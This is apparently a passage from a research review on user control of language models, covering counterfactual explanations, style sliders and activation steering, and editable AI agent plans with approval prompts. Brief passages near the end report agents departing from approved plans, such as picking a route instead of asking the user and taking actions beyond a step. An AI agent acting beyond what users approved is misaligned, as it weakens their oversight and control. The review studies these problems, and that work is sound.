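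This study appeared in September 2026, but its models date from 2024. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether the newest models can find a change that is both effective and minimal. Models now solve far harder maths problems than those in the 2025 test, so the newest ones may do considerably better, although skill at maths did not help o3 predict its own behaviour.

### Why open-ended text is harder

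In all these tests, the answer could flip from one option to another. A retirement toast has no options like "approve" and "refuse", so the user has to choose a property, such as whether the toast opens with a joke, and a person or program has to judge whether each text has it.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of open-ended text in this way. An explanation may show what a news summary will contain, even though nobody can predict its exact wording. GPT-4 Turbo explained how it had summarised an article, for example that it had included the key event and any quotations. The researchers split each explanation into separate points, and people checked whether a summary of another article followed them.

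The new summaries followed 81% to 89% of the points, compared with only 51% to 59% for answers to medical questions. The medical figure is less certain because the program that split up the explanations made many mistakes. The figure for summaries may also overstate the model's ability, since almost any decent summary includes the key event, and an explanation that mentions it can be accurate without telling users anything they would not have guessed.

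There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. "Write a roast for Taylor" differs from "Write a toast for Taylor" by one letter but asks for a very different speech. "Please compose a few words in Taylor's honour" shares few words with the toast prompt but asks for almost the same thing. A method that counts changed letters would select the roast as the closer prompt, while one that compares meanings would select the rewording.

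The way distance is measured matters even when the input is only three numbers. When Wachter and colleagues used a simpler distance measure on their law student data, one counterfactual gave a student an impossible grade average of −1.6. They could fix this by accounting for how much each number normally varies, but that fix doesn't carry over to a prompt, which has no such list of numbers.

Sampling is a third difficulty, because changing a prompt can make a joke more likely without guaranteeing one. Randomness limits predictions even for yes/no answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had two models answer the same questions many times and calculated how well a perfect predictor could do. For one model, Qwen3-32B, that predictor would have achieved only 77.8% of the possible improvement. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

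### Running the changed prompt

An interface could run both prompts several times and compare the results, rather than rely on the model's predictions about its own output. Suppose 30% of toasts open with a joke, and the user wants to know whether adding "keep it light" would make jokes more common. The table shows roughly how many toasts each prompt would need to produce for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

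| Share with a joke, original prompt | Share with a joke, changed prompt | Toasts needed per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 10 |
| 30% | 60% | 42 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |

For the middle row, the system would have to write 84 toasts to test one change. At 300 words each, that is about 25,000 words, and a person or another model would have to check every opening. The bank needed two runs of a classifier to check its claim about the £34,000 income.

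Finding a good change takes more computation than testing one. With 20 candidate changes, the system would need 42 toasts for each and another 42 for the original prompt, or 882 in total. Even if none of the changes had an effect, on average one would appear to have one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues could find the smallest change in their income data because they had only 1,920 cases to run, but a 20-word prompt with ten alternatives for each word has 10<sup>20</sup> versions.

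Whether it is worth generating hundreds of texts depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs one toast can generate three with each prompt and keep the best, without knowing why it is better. A company choosing a standard instruction for thousands of customers can easily justify generating 882 short texts.

A language model can also narrow the search by suggesting which changes to test. Its suggestions don't have to be reliable if the interface checks them before showing them to the user. For a yes/no answer that hardly varies between runs, each check takes one run in a new conversation. These checks would have rejected most of the changes in the 2025 test that were too small to change the answer, but more runs would be needed to find out whether a change was larger than necessary.

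### Letting another method find the reasons

A language model can also describe an explanation that another method produced. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024) presents a system that does this for students in online courses. One model predicts from course data whether a student will succeed. A separate method then calculates which parts of the data influenced the prediction, or what change would have altered it. A language model selects what to tell the student and turns it into advice, following one of several theories about how people explain things to each other.

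The language model can still leave out or distort part of the calculated result, but a developer can check its text against that result. Simple cases may not need a language model. Wachter and colleagues automatically turned their results into sentences, such as one giving the exam score that would have led to an average prediction for a student.

*iLLuMinaTE* generated 21,915 explanations with three language models and three methods of calculating the reasons. In a study with 114 university students, the students preferred these explanations to those of traditional methods 89.5% of the time. However, the traditional explanations came from tools that were not designed to give students advice. The result shows that students liked the wording and content, but it doesn't show whether the advice was right or helped them learn. In the Social Security experiment described earlier, people were just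 as satisfied with an agent that gave them empty explanations.

The study also simulated whether students could act on the advice. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis on the same system, describes this as simulating performance gains from the actions students selected after reading the explanations. A simulated gain is more informative than a preference because it depends on what students would do, but nobody observed these students carrying out the actions and getting better grades.

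The predicted gain can easily differ from the real benefit. Suppose students who watch the lectures early pass more often, mainly because they are more motivated. A model trained on their data would predict a better result for anyone who starts watching early, and a simulation based on that model would show a gain. But a student who followed advice to watch early without becoming more motivated might gain nothing. Measuring the real benefit would require a trial that randomly assigns students to different explanations and compares their later grades.

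This approach also needs a model whose inputs and predictions a separate method can analyse. A course platform has one, because it records what students do and predicts whether they will pass. To find out which words in the prompt for a retirement toast led to the joke, the separate method would again have to generate many toasts.

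## Sliders and menus for a language model's writing

Someone who finds a generated toast too solemn can add "keep it light" to the prompt, but it is hard to say in words exactly how light. Two writing tools from 2026 offer sliders for this. With Malleable Prompting, users turn words in their prompt into controls. DimSteer looks for ways a model's drafts already differ and offers a slider for each.

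In small studies, people met slightly more of their targets with Malleable Prompting than by writing prompts alone, and they found revising a text less tiring with DimSteer. But both tools have to regenerate the text to show the effect of a new slider position.

### Controls made from the user's own words

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Malleable Prompting with a request for a funny blog post that compares two phones in three paragraphs and includes a table. The tool turns "funny" into a slider, the number of paragraphs into a counter, the points of comparison into a menu and the table into an on/off switch. Users can also select any other phrase and choose a control for it.

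A user who has typed only the basic task can press a button that adds as many as three preferences to the prompt. In the study, participants used the button for 22 of their 24 first prompts and left 17 of the 22 expanded prompts unchanged. The button helps people who don't know what to specify, but it may also give them preferences they didn't have.

Menus and counters replace words in the prompt, so a user who changes a paragraph counter from 3 to 4 sends a prompt that asks for four paragraphs. Sliders and switches instead change the probabilities the model uses to pick each token.

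### How a slider changes the choice of words

At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the preference in the prompt and once without it. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is a token's probability with the preference, *p*<sub>0</sub> its probability without it and *s* the strength set on the slider, the tool gives the token a score of

*p*<sub>0</sub> × (*p*<sub>1</sub> / *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*s*</sup>.

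Suppose a word has a probability of 0.02 without the "funny" preference and 0.08 with it. The preference makes the word four times as likely, and a strength of 2 applies that factor twice, giving 0.02 × 4 × 4 = 0.32. The scores of all the words no longer add up to 1, so the tool renormalises them by dividing each one by the total.

In the table, that word is "glitter". "Funny" makes "plastic" less likely and has no effect on any other word.

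| Strength | Score of "glitter" | Probability of "glitter" | Probability of "plastic" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 26.7% | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 60.0% | 2.5% | 37.5% |

The slider runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. At 0 the preference has no effect, and at 1 the model behaves as it would with an ordinary prompt containing the word "funny". Most of the range is above 1, where the slider exaggerates the preference. At 3, a rare word has become the most likely choice, and some of its added probability comes from words that have nothing to do with being funny.

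If there are several sliders, the tool combines their effects. For each token, the model runs once for every slider and switch, plus twice for the rest of the prompt. Three sliders therefore take five runs, where an ordinary prompt takes one. The tool does these runs in parallel, which limits the extra waiting time but not the extra computation.

The method builds on *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which used the same difference in probabilities to control how much a model's answer reflects facts about the user. (On its scale, an ordinary prompt has a strength of 0 instead of 1.) In one example, a person who likes comedies asks about the science-fiction film *Blade Runner 2049*. At the highest strength, the model describes exchanges between the film's androids as humorous and one actor's delivery as campy. The researchers present this as successful personalisation, and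 15 people did rate answers at higher strengths as more personalised. But a comedy fan who trusted that answer would be disappointed, because the film is not a comedy.

Zhang and colleagues' own examples have a similar problem. They used their tool to generate explanations of what a language model is at four strengths of "playful". The three playful versions leave out the plain version's warning that such models sometimes produce incorrect or biased information. The researchers write that the examples preserve the underlying content, but this warning is a fairly important part of it. These are single samples, so the slider may not have caused the omission.

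### Testing the strength of the sliders

One study participant complained about ordinary prompting: "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%." A good slider should avoid this by changing the text in proportion to the setting.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 writing requests and varied one to three traits at a time, such as formality, over seven levels. They compared their method with numeric instructions in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". A language model rated how strongly each text showed the trait, also from 1 to 7. Ideally, raising a setting by one level would raise the rating by one point, giving a slope of 1. The slope was 0.61 for the new method and 0.32 for numeric instructions.

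The method clearly had a stronger effect, but the test covered a much wider range of strengths than users get. It used seven levels from −10 to 10, spaced 3.33 apart, while the finished slider runs only from 0 to 3, less than one of those steps. The researchers chose the slider's range because the effect hardly grew beyond 3.33 and users would have found negative strengths hard to interpret. The test therefore shows that the method can change a trait a great deal, but not that users will notice a move from 1.5 to 2.

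The ratings are also approximate, since the model agreed only moderately with human raters. A second model gave similar slopes, 0.58 and 0.31. In its ratings, the method's slope was 0.74 when only one trait varied but 0.43 when three did, so a slider has less effect when the user also moves others.

The results varied greatly between traits. The slope for "tense" rose from 0.10 with numeric instructions to 0.99 with the new method, and the slope for "anger" rose from 0.17 to 0.81. But the slope for "friendly" fell from 0.34 to 0.10, and "agreeable", "generous", "warmth" and "active" also did no better than with numeric instructions. This is a drawback for a writing tool, because users need a friendly tone far more often than a tense one.

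### Highlights that show a slider's influence

When a user clicks on a control, Malleable Prompting highlights the words that control made more likely in green and those it made less likely in red. The tool divides each word's probability under the current settings by its probability with that one slider at 0. Words with a ratio above 1.1 are green, and those with a ratio below 0.9 are red. In the toy table, "glitter" at strength 2 has a ratio of 26.7 / 2 = 13.3, so it would be green.

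These highlights explain existing text, but they also suggest what would happen if the user moved the slider further. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the highlights predicted whether a word would become more or less likely at another setting. The prediction was right for 81.4% of highlighted words, compared with 67.2% of neutral words. Green highlights were right 85.1% of the time and red ones only 58.1%, so users would do well to rely mainly on the green ones.

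The test kept the text fixed and only recalculated the probabilities of its words, but in practice, moving the slider produces a new text. If an early sentence changes, the highlighted joke may disappear even though the user asked for a funnier text.

### Twelve people and three audiences

In the user study, 12 people who used AI for writing every day tried both Malleable Prompting and an ordinary chat window. Both ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. As in Vafa and colleagues' steerability test, participants had to reproduce given texts. With each tool, they wrote either an email about a schedule change or an explanation of language models, and adapted it to three audiences in turn. Each version had four target preferences. For example, one email had to address a client, sound formal and apologetic, and use short paragraphs.

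Texts written with Malleable Prompting met an average of 3.61 of the four preferences, compared with 3.31 for those written in the chat window (*p* = 0.036), or roughly one more preference for every three texts. The raters did not know which tool had produced a text, so their scores are better evidence than participants' own impressions. But with only 12 people, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

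Participants also rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with Malleable Prompting and 4.08 with the chat window. Sliders accounted for 86% of all adjustments. But the chat window also lacked the suggested preferences, the highlights and the map of earlier versions, any of which could have contributed to the results. The study had no placebo sliders, so it can't show how much the working ones helped.

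Most participants preferred Malleable Prompting when style mattered, but eight of the 12 said plain prompting was often better for simple, well-defined tasks. There is little reason to set up sliders for a two-line reply.

### Finding sliders in a model's own drafts

Malleable Prompting needs someone to name a preference before it can provide a control for it. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, take their controls from the variation between a model's drafts. The randomness that makes a single preview unreliable is useful here, because it reveals what else the model might have written. One of their prompts asks for an urgent message about a crashed computer system, and DimSteer handles it as follows:

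1. Qwen3.5-4B, another small open model, writes 30 drafts from the same prompt.
2. Inside the model, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as activations. DimSteer takes the lists from layer 21 and averages them over each draft, which leaves one list per draft.
3. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the direction in which these 30 lists differ most. If each list had only two numbers, the drafts would be 30 points on a sheet of paper, and this direction would run along the longest part of the cloud. The method then finds the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. DimSteer keeps up to three directions.
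4. Another language model compares three drafts from each end of a direction and names the main difference in one or two words. For the urgent message, the labels were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness".
5. When the user moves a slider, Qwen writes the text again, and DimSteer adds the slider's direction to the activations in layer 21 at every token.

The last step is activation steering. If *h* is the model's internal state at a token, ‖*h*‖ its length, *v* the slider's direction with a length of 1, and *a* the slider's setting, the new state is

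*h*′ = *h* + *a* × ‖*h*‖ × *v*.

Suppose the state has only two numbers, (3, 4), so its length is 5, and the slider's direction is (0, 1). At a setting of 0.2, DimSteer adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the second number, and the state becomes (3, 5). The slider runs from −1.5 to 1.5. At 1.5, DimSteer adds 7.5, one and a half times the original state's length, and the state becomes (3, 11.5). The researchers chose this limit by checking whether the model still wrote fluently and kept to the task.

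Users can also add a slider by typing the name of a quality. DimSteer then has the model write some texts with more of that quality and some with less, and uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as the slider's direction.

A direction found this way may not correspond to a style. If the drafts differ mainly in length, the first slider may control length, whatever its label. The label is only a language model's summary of six drafts. Mallavarapu and Gu therefore treat each slider as a hypothesis that the user has to test.

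### Do the discovered sliders match what people want?

The same researchers had tested the discovery method separately in *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026). They asked eight people which sliders they would like for 20 prompts and collected 245 requests. The method supplied two sliders per prompt. With Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the supplied sliders matched a request, and each pair covered an average of 43.6% of a person's requests for a prompt. Two sliders could have covered at most 51.7%, because people typically asked for about four.

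A program decided what counted as a match, using a fairly loose standard that could accept "cynicism" for "sarcasm". But loose matching can't explain the whole result, because sliders derived from the wording of the drafts instead of the model's activations matched only 38.4% of the time.

The method did much worse with DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3% of the sliders matched a request. That model's drafts differed mainly in structure and formatting, so the first two directions captured little variation in style. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test for each new model. Even with Qwen, the researchers found only 82.5% of the sliders again when they generated new sets of drafts.

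### Less effort, but no clear preference

In the DimSteer study, 16 people revised five texts with the sliders and the same five by writing prompts. Both versions used the same model, and half the participants started with each. The table shows their median ratings on 7-point scales, along with figures from the activity logs.

| Measure | Prompts only | DimSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
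| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Median revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 participants found DimSteer less mentally demanding and were faster with it. Results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small study. The difference in perceived success was not significant.

However, nobody independently rated the finished texts, so the study can't show whether they were equally good. The researchers also told participants using DimSteer to rely on its three sliders and not write further prompts. This gave them fewer things to try than they would have had with a text box, which could account for some of the time saved.

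The limited options may also explain why less effort did not lead to a clear preference. Nine participants felt more in control with DimSteer and seven with prompts. They split eight to eight on which tool they would rather use for their own writing. Several wanted both, and the full version of DimSteer allows written instructions alongside the sliders.

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One person, who wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, liked the "Dissonance" slider and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it."

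Some of the other comments suggest that the sliders mostly gave participants better words for what they wanted. One participant who wanted a message to have "more seriousness" recognised "Formality" as the right term, and another who wanted to get straight to the point chose "Directness". Both could probably have got a similar result by prompting in their own words.

A smaller follow-up also suggests the result is less dramatic. Eight other people saw DimSteer's labels for the four prompts that all participants had shared, mixed with labels that GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chatbot, had suggested for the same prompts. They said they would have thought of DimSteer's labels themselves in 52% of cases, and of the chatbot's in 68%. They judged 81% of DimSteer's labels useful and 84% of the chatbot's. More of DimSteer's labels were both useful and unexpected (29% compared with 17%). But asking a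 chatbot for three ideas takes much less work than analysing 30 drafts, and the study did not test how well sliders based on the chatbot's ideas would work.

### Side effects of steering a model's internal state

Participants gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 to the statement that DimSteer's slider labels accurately described the changes. They were less sure that the sliders changed *only* what the labels described, with a median of 4.5, which was not significantly above the neutral midpoint.

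*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, from October 2026, measures such side effects for activation steering in general. Its set of tests, SteerScope, covers 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including prompts and further training. The researchers used each method to make two Gemma 2 models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) include particular concepts in their answers. They then measured how strongly the concept appeared and how much the model's results worsened on 11 other measures, which cover fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, language understanding, maths, following instructions, truthfulness, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

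No activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. When the researchers tried a million random weightings of the measures, this held in more than 99% of them, or in about 90% when a few measures received most of the weight.

The next table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter model on English questions. All three columns use a scale from 0 to 2. DimSteer's discovered sliders most resemble the principal-components method, and the sliders that users name themselves most resemble the method based on a difference between averages. A-PSR is a trained method that adjusts the steering strength at each token.

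| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Principal component | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The principal component reduced fluency more than it increased the effect. A-PSR had a stronger effect than the prompt, but also larger losses. At a similar setting, its average loss across all 11 measures was 12% of their range.

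DimSteer's sliders may harm answers less than this comparison suggests. SteerScope often steered answers toward concepts unrelated to the question, whereas DimSteer's directions come from drafts that all answer the user's prompt. But SteerScope also used written prompts to add these unrelated concepts, and those answers lost very little relevance.

The effects on ability and safety were less uniform than the overall result. Some steering methods outperformed prompts on particular tests of ability. Methods that did well on one measure could do badly on another, so a developer can't conclude from fluent text that a slider is safe. In the larger model, for instance, a method's tendency to refuse harmless requests was weakly or negatively correlated with most of its other side effects.

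The direction of a slider can also matter. Weak steering sometimes improved the smaller model's score on a knowledge test, but reversing the direction removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. A two-way slider could therefore make the model less accurate when the user moves it one way but not the other. No one has tested whether the sliders in DimSteer or Malleable Prompting affect factual accuracy. SteerScope also did not include Malleable Prompting's method, which changes the probabilities of words rather than the model's internal state.

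All this evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models usually follow instructions better, so these tools' advantage over numeric instructions in a prompt could well shrink. Testing this requires the ability to change a model's activations for DimSteer and access to its token probabilities for Malleable Prompting. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of either tool on a leading commercial model.

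### What users see before they commit

Malleable Prompting has no preview. The user sets the controls, presses a button and reads the result. One participant found that with a complicated quality such as "professional", they had to "test the maximum first" before they could make sense of the positions in between. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could show sample texts for the two ends of each slider. In the current version, users can at least return to any earlier text and its settings.

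DimSteer already shows an example for each end of a slider. The examples answer the user's own prompt, which makes them more useful than OpenAI's stock samples of ChatGPT's personalities. However, they come from the original 30 drafts, which the model wrote without steering. They show the direction of the change, but moving the slider all the way could produce a much more extreme text. They also don't show the effect of moving two sliders at once.

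Users waited about 15 seconds to see the actual result of each new slider position, because the model had to write the whole text again. The tool saved finished texts, so returning to an earlier position was immediate. With four or five slider changes per task, participants were waiting for roughly a third of the time.

Preparing every result in advance would take about 85 minutes at that speed, because three sliders with seven positions each have 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations. DimSteer ran on a single modest graphics chip, and better hardware would shorten the wait considerably but wouldn't reduce the amount of computation. By contrast, Öncel and colleagues' film recommender can update its list almost instantly.

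Previewing only the two ends of each of three sliders would require six texts, which would take about 90 seconds to generate one after another. The tool could also generate only the opening of each text. The first 30 words of a 300-word text take roughly a tenth of the computation and are probably enough to judge the tone, but a user reading only those words would not notice that a warning near the end was missing.

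Malleable Prompting could offer one kind of preview with little extra computation. For every word in the current text, the tool has already calculated the probabilities with and without each preference, and it can combine them for a new slider position without running the model again. As the user drags the slider, the tool could mark the first place where a different word becomes more likely than the current one. The model would still have to write everything after that word.

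## Editing an AI agent's plan before it acts

A system can preview a generated text in full only by writing it. An AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can provide a preview with less work. Many agents start by writing a plan, and a few lines can summarize several minutes of searching, clicking and calculating. If users can edit the plan, they can also use it to control what the agent does.

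*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft whose plans typically had only two steps. In a test on live websites, its median running time was just under two minutes when it succeeded and almost four when it failed. If reading a plan takes 20 seconds and a failed run wastes four minutes, reading every plan saves time overall when the user catches a fatal mistake in more than one plan in twelve. Catching fewer mistakes would justify the reading if a failed run could also spend money or email the wrong person.

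### How a request becomes a plan

Magentic-UI is a team of agents. One browses the web, one writes and runs code, and one handles files. Another, the orchestrator, directs the team and communicates with the user. A task goes through these stages:

1. The user types a request. If the orchestrator finds it unclear, it asks a question.
2. The orchestrator writes a plan. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent responsible. If the user wants a table of recent papers on a topic, the browsing agent finds the papers in step 1 and the coding agent makes the table in step 2.
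3. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan.
4. The team starts work when the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept".
5. The orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, the orchestrator writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

The plan's steps are ordinary sentences, so users can change them without learning a special notation. But a plan can't contain branches, such as what to do if a hotel is full. It shows what happens if everything goes well, like the best-case preview of a pupil's mastery level.

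### Simulated users and real ones

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with language models playing the part of users. The 162 test questions can require web searches, files and code. The system answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for solving each question.

This gain does not measure how much editing a plan helps, because the simulated user also advised the agents when they got stuck and supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks. Those answers could in principle account for most of the improvement. The simulated user also had a worked-out way to solve each question, which people rarely have when they ask an agent for help.

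Twelve people then tried the system for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Seven edited plans before the agents started work, usually to add personal preferences. Five thought the plans were wordy or put too much into single steps. Three were disappointed that the system did not adopt their changes. An edit that the agents ignore is effectively a placebo control, and a user busy with something else may never notice.

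### Changing the plan halfway through

A user often can't tell whether step 4 of a plan makes sense before seeing what step 2 has found. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets scientists move back and forth between planning and doing inside a document editor. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, such as how AI agents could ask people for feedback, and the agent proposes several plans. The researcher picks one, and it becomes an editable list of steps.

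In Cocoa, the researcher can assign each step of the plan to the agent or to themselves. For example, the agent could list relevant topics, the researcher could choose a few important papers, and the agent could then search for similar ones. The researcher can run the whole plan or one step at a time, and correct a step's results before the next step uses them. If an edit makes later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them.

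Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one question from their own work and a chat window with the same underlying agent for another. They changed 28 of the 86 agent-written steps they completed in Cocoa. They rated how easily they could steer the system towards something helpful at a median of 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with the chat window (*p* = 0.005). Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results did not differ significantly.

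These ratings measure how steerable the system felt, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether people reached a particular goal. The chat window also had no plan, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from seeing a plan, editing it, or running it step by step. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a version with an editable plan but no stepwise execution would have been a useful comparison.

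Participants in the lab gave nearly every step to the agent, partly because they were curious and had little time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week in their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments and deciding what was new about an idea. Running the plan one step at a time also let participants use early results to anticipate later ones. Some checked the list of papers before letting the agent summarise them, because a bad list would have wasted the work that followed.

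### What a travel plan leaves out

Suppose Eva, who lives in Antwerp, asks an agent to book a weekend in Paris for two, with a hotel for at most €150 a night. The agent has stored her work address in Brussels, and writes this plan:

1. Find trains from Brussels to Paris on Friday evening and back on Sunday.
2. Find central hotels for two people at up to €150 a night.
3. Book the cheapest suitable trains and room.

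Eva sees "Brussels" in the plan and changes it to "Antwerp" in a few seconds. Without the plan, she might not have noticed the mistake until the tickets arrived.

She accepts the rest. In step 3, the agent finds a room for €140 a night that she can't cancel and the same room for €148 with free cancellation. It books the first, as the plan says. Eva would gladly have paid €16 more for the two nights, because a friend who is coming along may fall ill. Choosing the "cheapest" room meant ignoring cancellation terms, which she had no reason to think of when she read the plan, since nothing in it was false. The agent had no reason to mention them either, because it wrote the plan before it had seen any rooms.

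In the Magentic-UI study, one participant noticed that the agents looking up aquarium prices had assumed the user did not live in Washington State. Another saw that the agents were not using the aquarium's official website, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

One possible remedy is to list the agent's assumptions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. A list also can't include anything the agent hasn't identified as an assumption.

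### Six everyday tasks with and without the user

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on editable plans. The analysis covered 248 people recruited online, who each completed six everyday tasks in a simulation with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The tasks involved no real money or bookings, but participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

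The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group only watched. A second could edit the agent's plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. A third could not change the plan but checked each action before the agent took it, and could approve, comment on or replace it. The fourth could both edit the plan and check each action.

Three of the six original plans were sound and three had a flaw. The table shows how often each group ended up with a correct result.

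| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Watched only | Edited plan | Checked actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Both exchanges in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Paying off a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | Unnecessary last step | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | None | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
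| Booking flights | None | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly, so involving users had no clear overall effect on the results.

### When edits helped and when they did harm

Editing helped significantly with the currency exchanges. The software turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action, so a step with two exchanges produced only the first. Users who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step. Those who could only check actions could not add the second exchange, and none of them succeeded.

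Even with the right tool, only about one person in eight managed both exchanges. A tutorial had explained the rule, but the flawed step looks correct to anyone not thinking of that rule. To spot the problem, users had to know how the software would interpret the plan. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step while the user is still editing, so the user can see that the second exchange is missing.

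Editing did significant harm in the alarm task, where the original plan was already correct. Success was lower in both groups that could edit the plan. The request was slightly confusing, since the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning but at 8:00 in the evening on Thursdays. The plan was to set all five alarms, cancel Thursday's and add a new one.

Editing can't improve a perfect plan but can make it worse, so inviting everyone to edit carried some risk. People may also feel they should change something when a study gives them editing buttons. Across all tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some deletions probably removed details that looked redundant but that the agent needed. The researchers had excluded four participants who produced more than three low-quality plans, so the real harm may be slightly larger.

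People who could edit plans also found the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating, and they were less confident about the plans. Half of the plans had a flaw, so lower confidence was not necessarily bad, but it did not help people identify the flawed ones.

### Plausible plans and unearned trust

After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct result. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, the published figures imply that an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans and the same percentage trusted the sound ones, so their trust was unrelated to the quality of the plan. Being able to edit the plans did not help people judge them better, and in the alarm task it made their judgements worse.

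He et al. attribute the misplaced trust to how plausible the plans looked. All six had a clear numbered structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

The measure is somewhat unfair to participants, though. It counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although that plan led to a correct payment 78% of the time without any help. It counted trust in the Japan plan as correct, although the trip almost always went wrong. A person deciding whether to press "accept" cares about the result, which the written plan did not reliably predict.

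The agent was also far weaker than those of late 2026, so its error rates are out of date. Better agents write fewer flawed plans, so users have fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to damage a sound plan by editing it. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to find, because a user who has accepted fifty good plans has little reason to study the next one closely.

### When the agent departs from the plan

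The Japan trip failed after the planning stage. Step 2 of the plan was to show the user several routes and ask them to choose one. Instead, the agent usually selected the first route, which did not match the request. Checking the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most people who could have corrected the choice did not.

Across all tasks, 717 plans were sound when execution began, but 235 of them led to a wrong result. Judging by the success rates for each task, about 200 of these failures came from the Japan trip. The experiment shows that one bad choice during execution can ruin a plan that needed no editing, but not that a third of good plans generally fail.

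Within each step, Magentic-UI's agents could also take several actions and change their approach without going back to the orchestrator, and Mozannar and colleagues often saw them do more than the step described. Accepting the same plan twice can therefore lead to different actions, much as the same prompt can lead to different texts.

More detailed plans would leave less room for this, but they would also take longer to read. Another option is to involve the user during the work, as Cocoa does. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that lets users step in at each action. In a study with 16 people, users found errors that the researchers say a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. Following every step takes more of the user's time, though, and for a simple task they might as well do the work themselves.

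### Asking again before irreversible steps

Magentic-UI also asks for approval of individual actions, but only if they might be hard to undo. Its developers sorted actions into three types. The agents can scroll down a page without asking, because scrolling never has lasting effects. They must always ask before uploading a file. Clicking a button could be harmless or could complete a purchase, so a language model decides for each click whether the user needs to approve it.

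A request just before payment could show Eva the room, the price and the words "no free cancellation". By then the agent has all three details, which it lacked when it wrote the plan. A request that showed only the hotel's name and "€280" would have hidden the problem again.

Approval requests are useful only if people read them. Six of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, while several wanted to approve payments. Three thought it excessive to have to approve a new plan right after asking for the change themselves. If one action in a hundred is a mistake and the agent asks about every action, the user has to press "yes" 99 times for each time they should press "no". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.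 Careful approval is also hard because the user has to remember the goal, the plan and what the agent has already done.

Designers have therefore tried to make agents ask fewer but better questions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent looks for unresolved choices with serious consequences before it carries out a plan, and asks the user about them. The agent also reviews any significant changes it made along the way before it reports back. This workflow could catch Eva's cancellation terms if the agent recognised them as a choice with serious consequences.

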